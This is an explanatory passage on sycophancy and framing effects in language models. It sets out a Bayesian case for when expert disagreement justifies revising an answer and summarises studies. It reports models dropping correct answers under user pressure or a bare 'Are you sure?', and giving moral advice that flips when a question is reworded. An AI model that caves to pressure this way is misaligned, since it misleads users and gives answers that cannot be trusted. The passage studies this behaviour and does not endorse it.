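Suppose a model gives a medical claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a specialist would make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, hearing it from the specialist multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the probability to about 69%. Someone who knows little about the subject might make the claim 55% of the time when it is true and 45% when it is false, which would raise the probability only to about 23%. So a model can be right to change its answer when it has reason to believe that the user who disagrees is an expert. A user's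 confidence should affect the answer only to the extent that confident people are more often right.

The models don't seem to follow this pattern. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a user's opinion could override a model's learned knowledge regardless of the expertise the user claimed, and opinions phrased in the first person had more effect than those in the third. It also cites a finding that adding "Are you sure?" can make a model reverse a correct answer, though the question contains no evidence except perhaps a hint that the user doubts the answer.

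Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, reward a model separately for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence, so that it can't do well just by refusing to change its mind. The training reduced sycophancy in all five models they tried. It also improved results by up to 17 points on a kind of pressure that the training hadn't included. A model that had only memorised replies to particular forms of pressure shouldn't have improved there.

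### People, fixed scripts and consistent reasoners

Framing affects people too, so a framing effect alone is poor evidence that a model isn't reasoning. However, *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that models' biases in clinical recommendations were in many cases larger than those of practising doctors.

A script could avoid framing effects entirely by giving every moral question the same stock line, but it would show no judgement. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point in the title of their article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A script that always answered "no" would be just as constant, but its advice would reverse whenever someone reversed the question, producing a gap of 100 points between wordings. The models in the Reddit experiment had gaps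 of 10 to 34 points. They tended towards "no" but still responded to the dilemma most of the time.

A consistent reasoner would first decide what to do about the roommate, then work out whether that meant answering "yes" or "no". A model that reverses its advice when the question is reworded has failed to do this, but the size of the change matters. If it recommends leaving the meeting 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another, it was close to undecided, and a small effect of wording was enough to change its usual answer. A move from 90% to 10% would be much stronger evidence that the wording determined the advice. Many published results give only an average across dilemmas, which could reflect small shifts on many dilemmas or large shifts on a few.

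Lee and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged the models to consider moral principles before committing to "yes" or "no". The models then answered "no" to both wordings less often and made consistent choices more often, though the prompts sometimes pushed them towards action instead. Some models can apparently judge more consistently when they don't have to answer at once.
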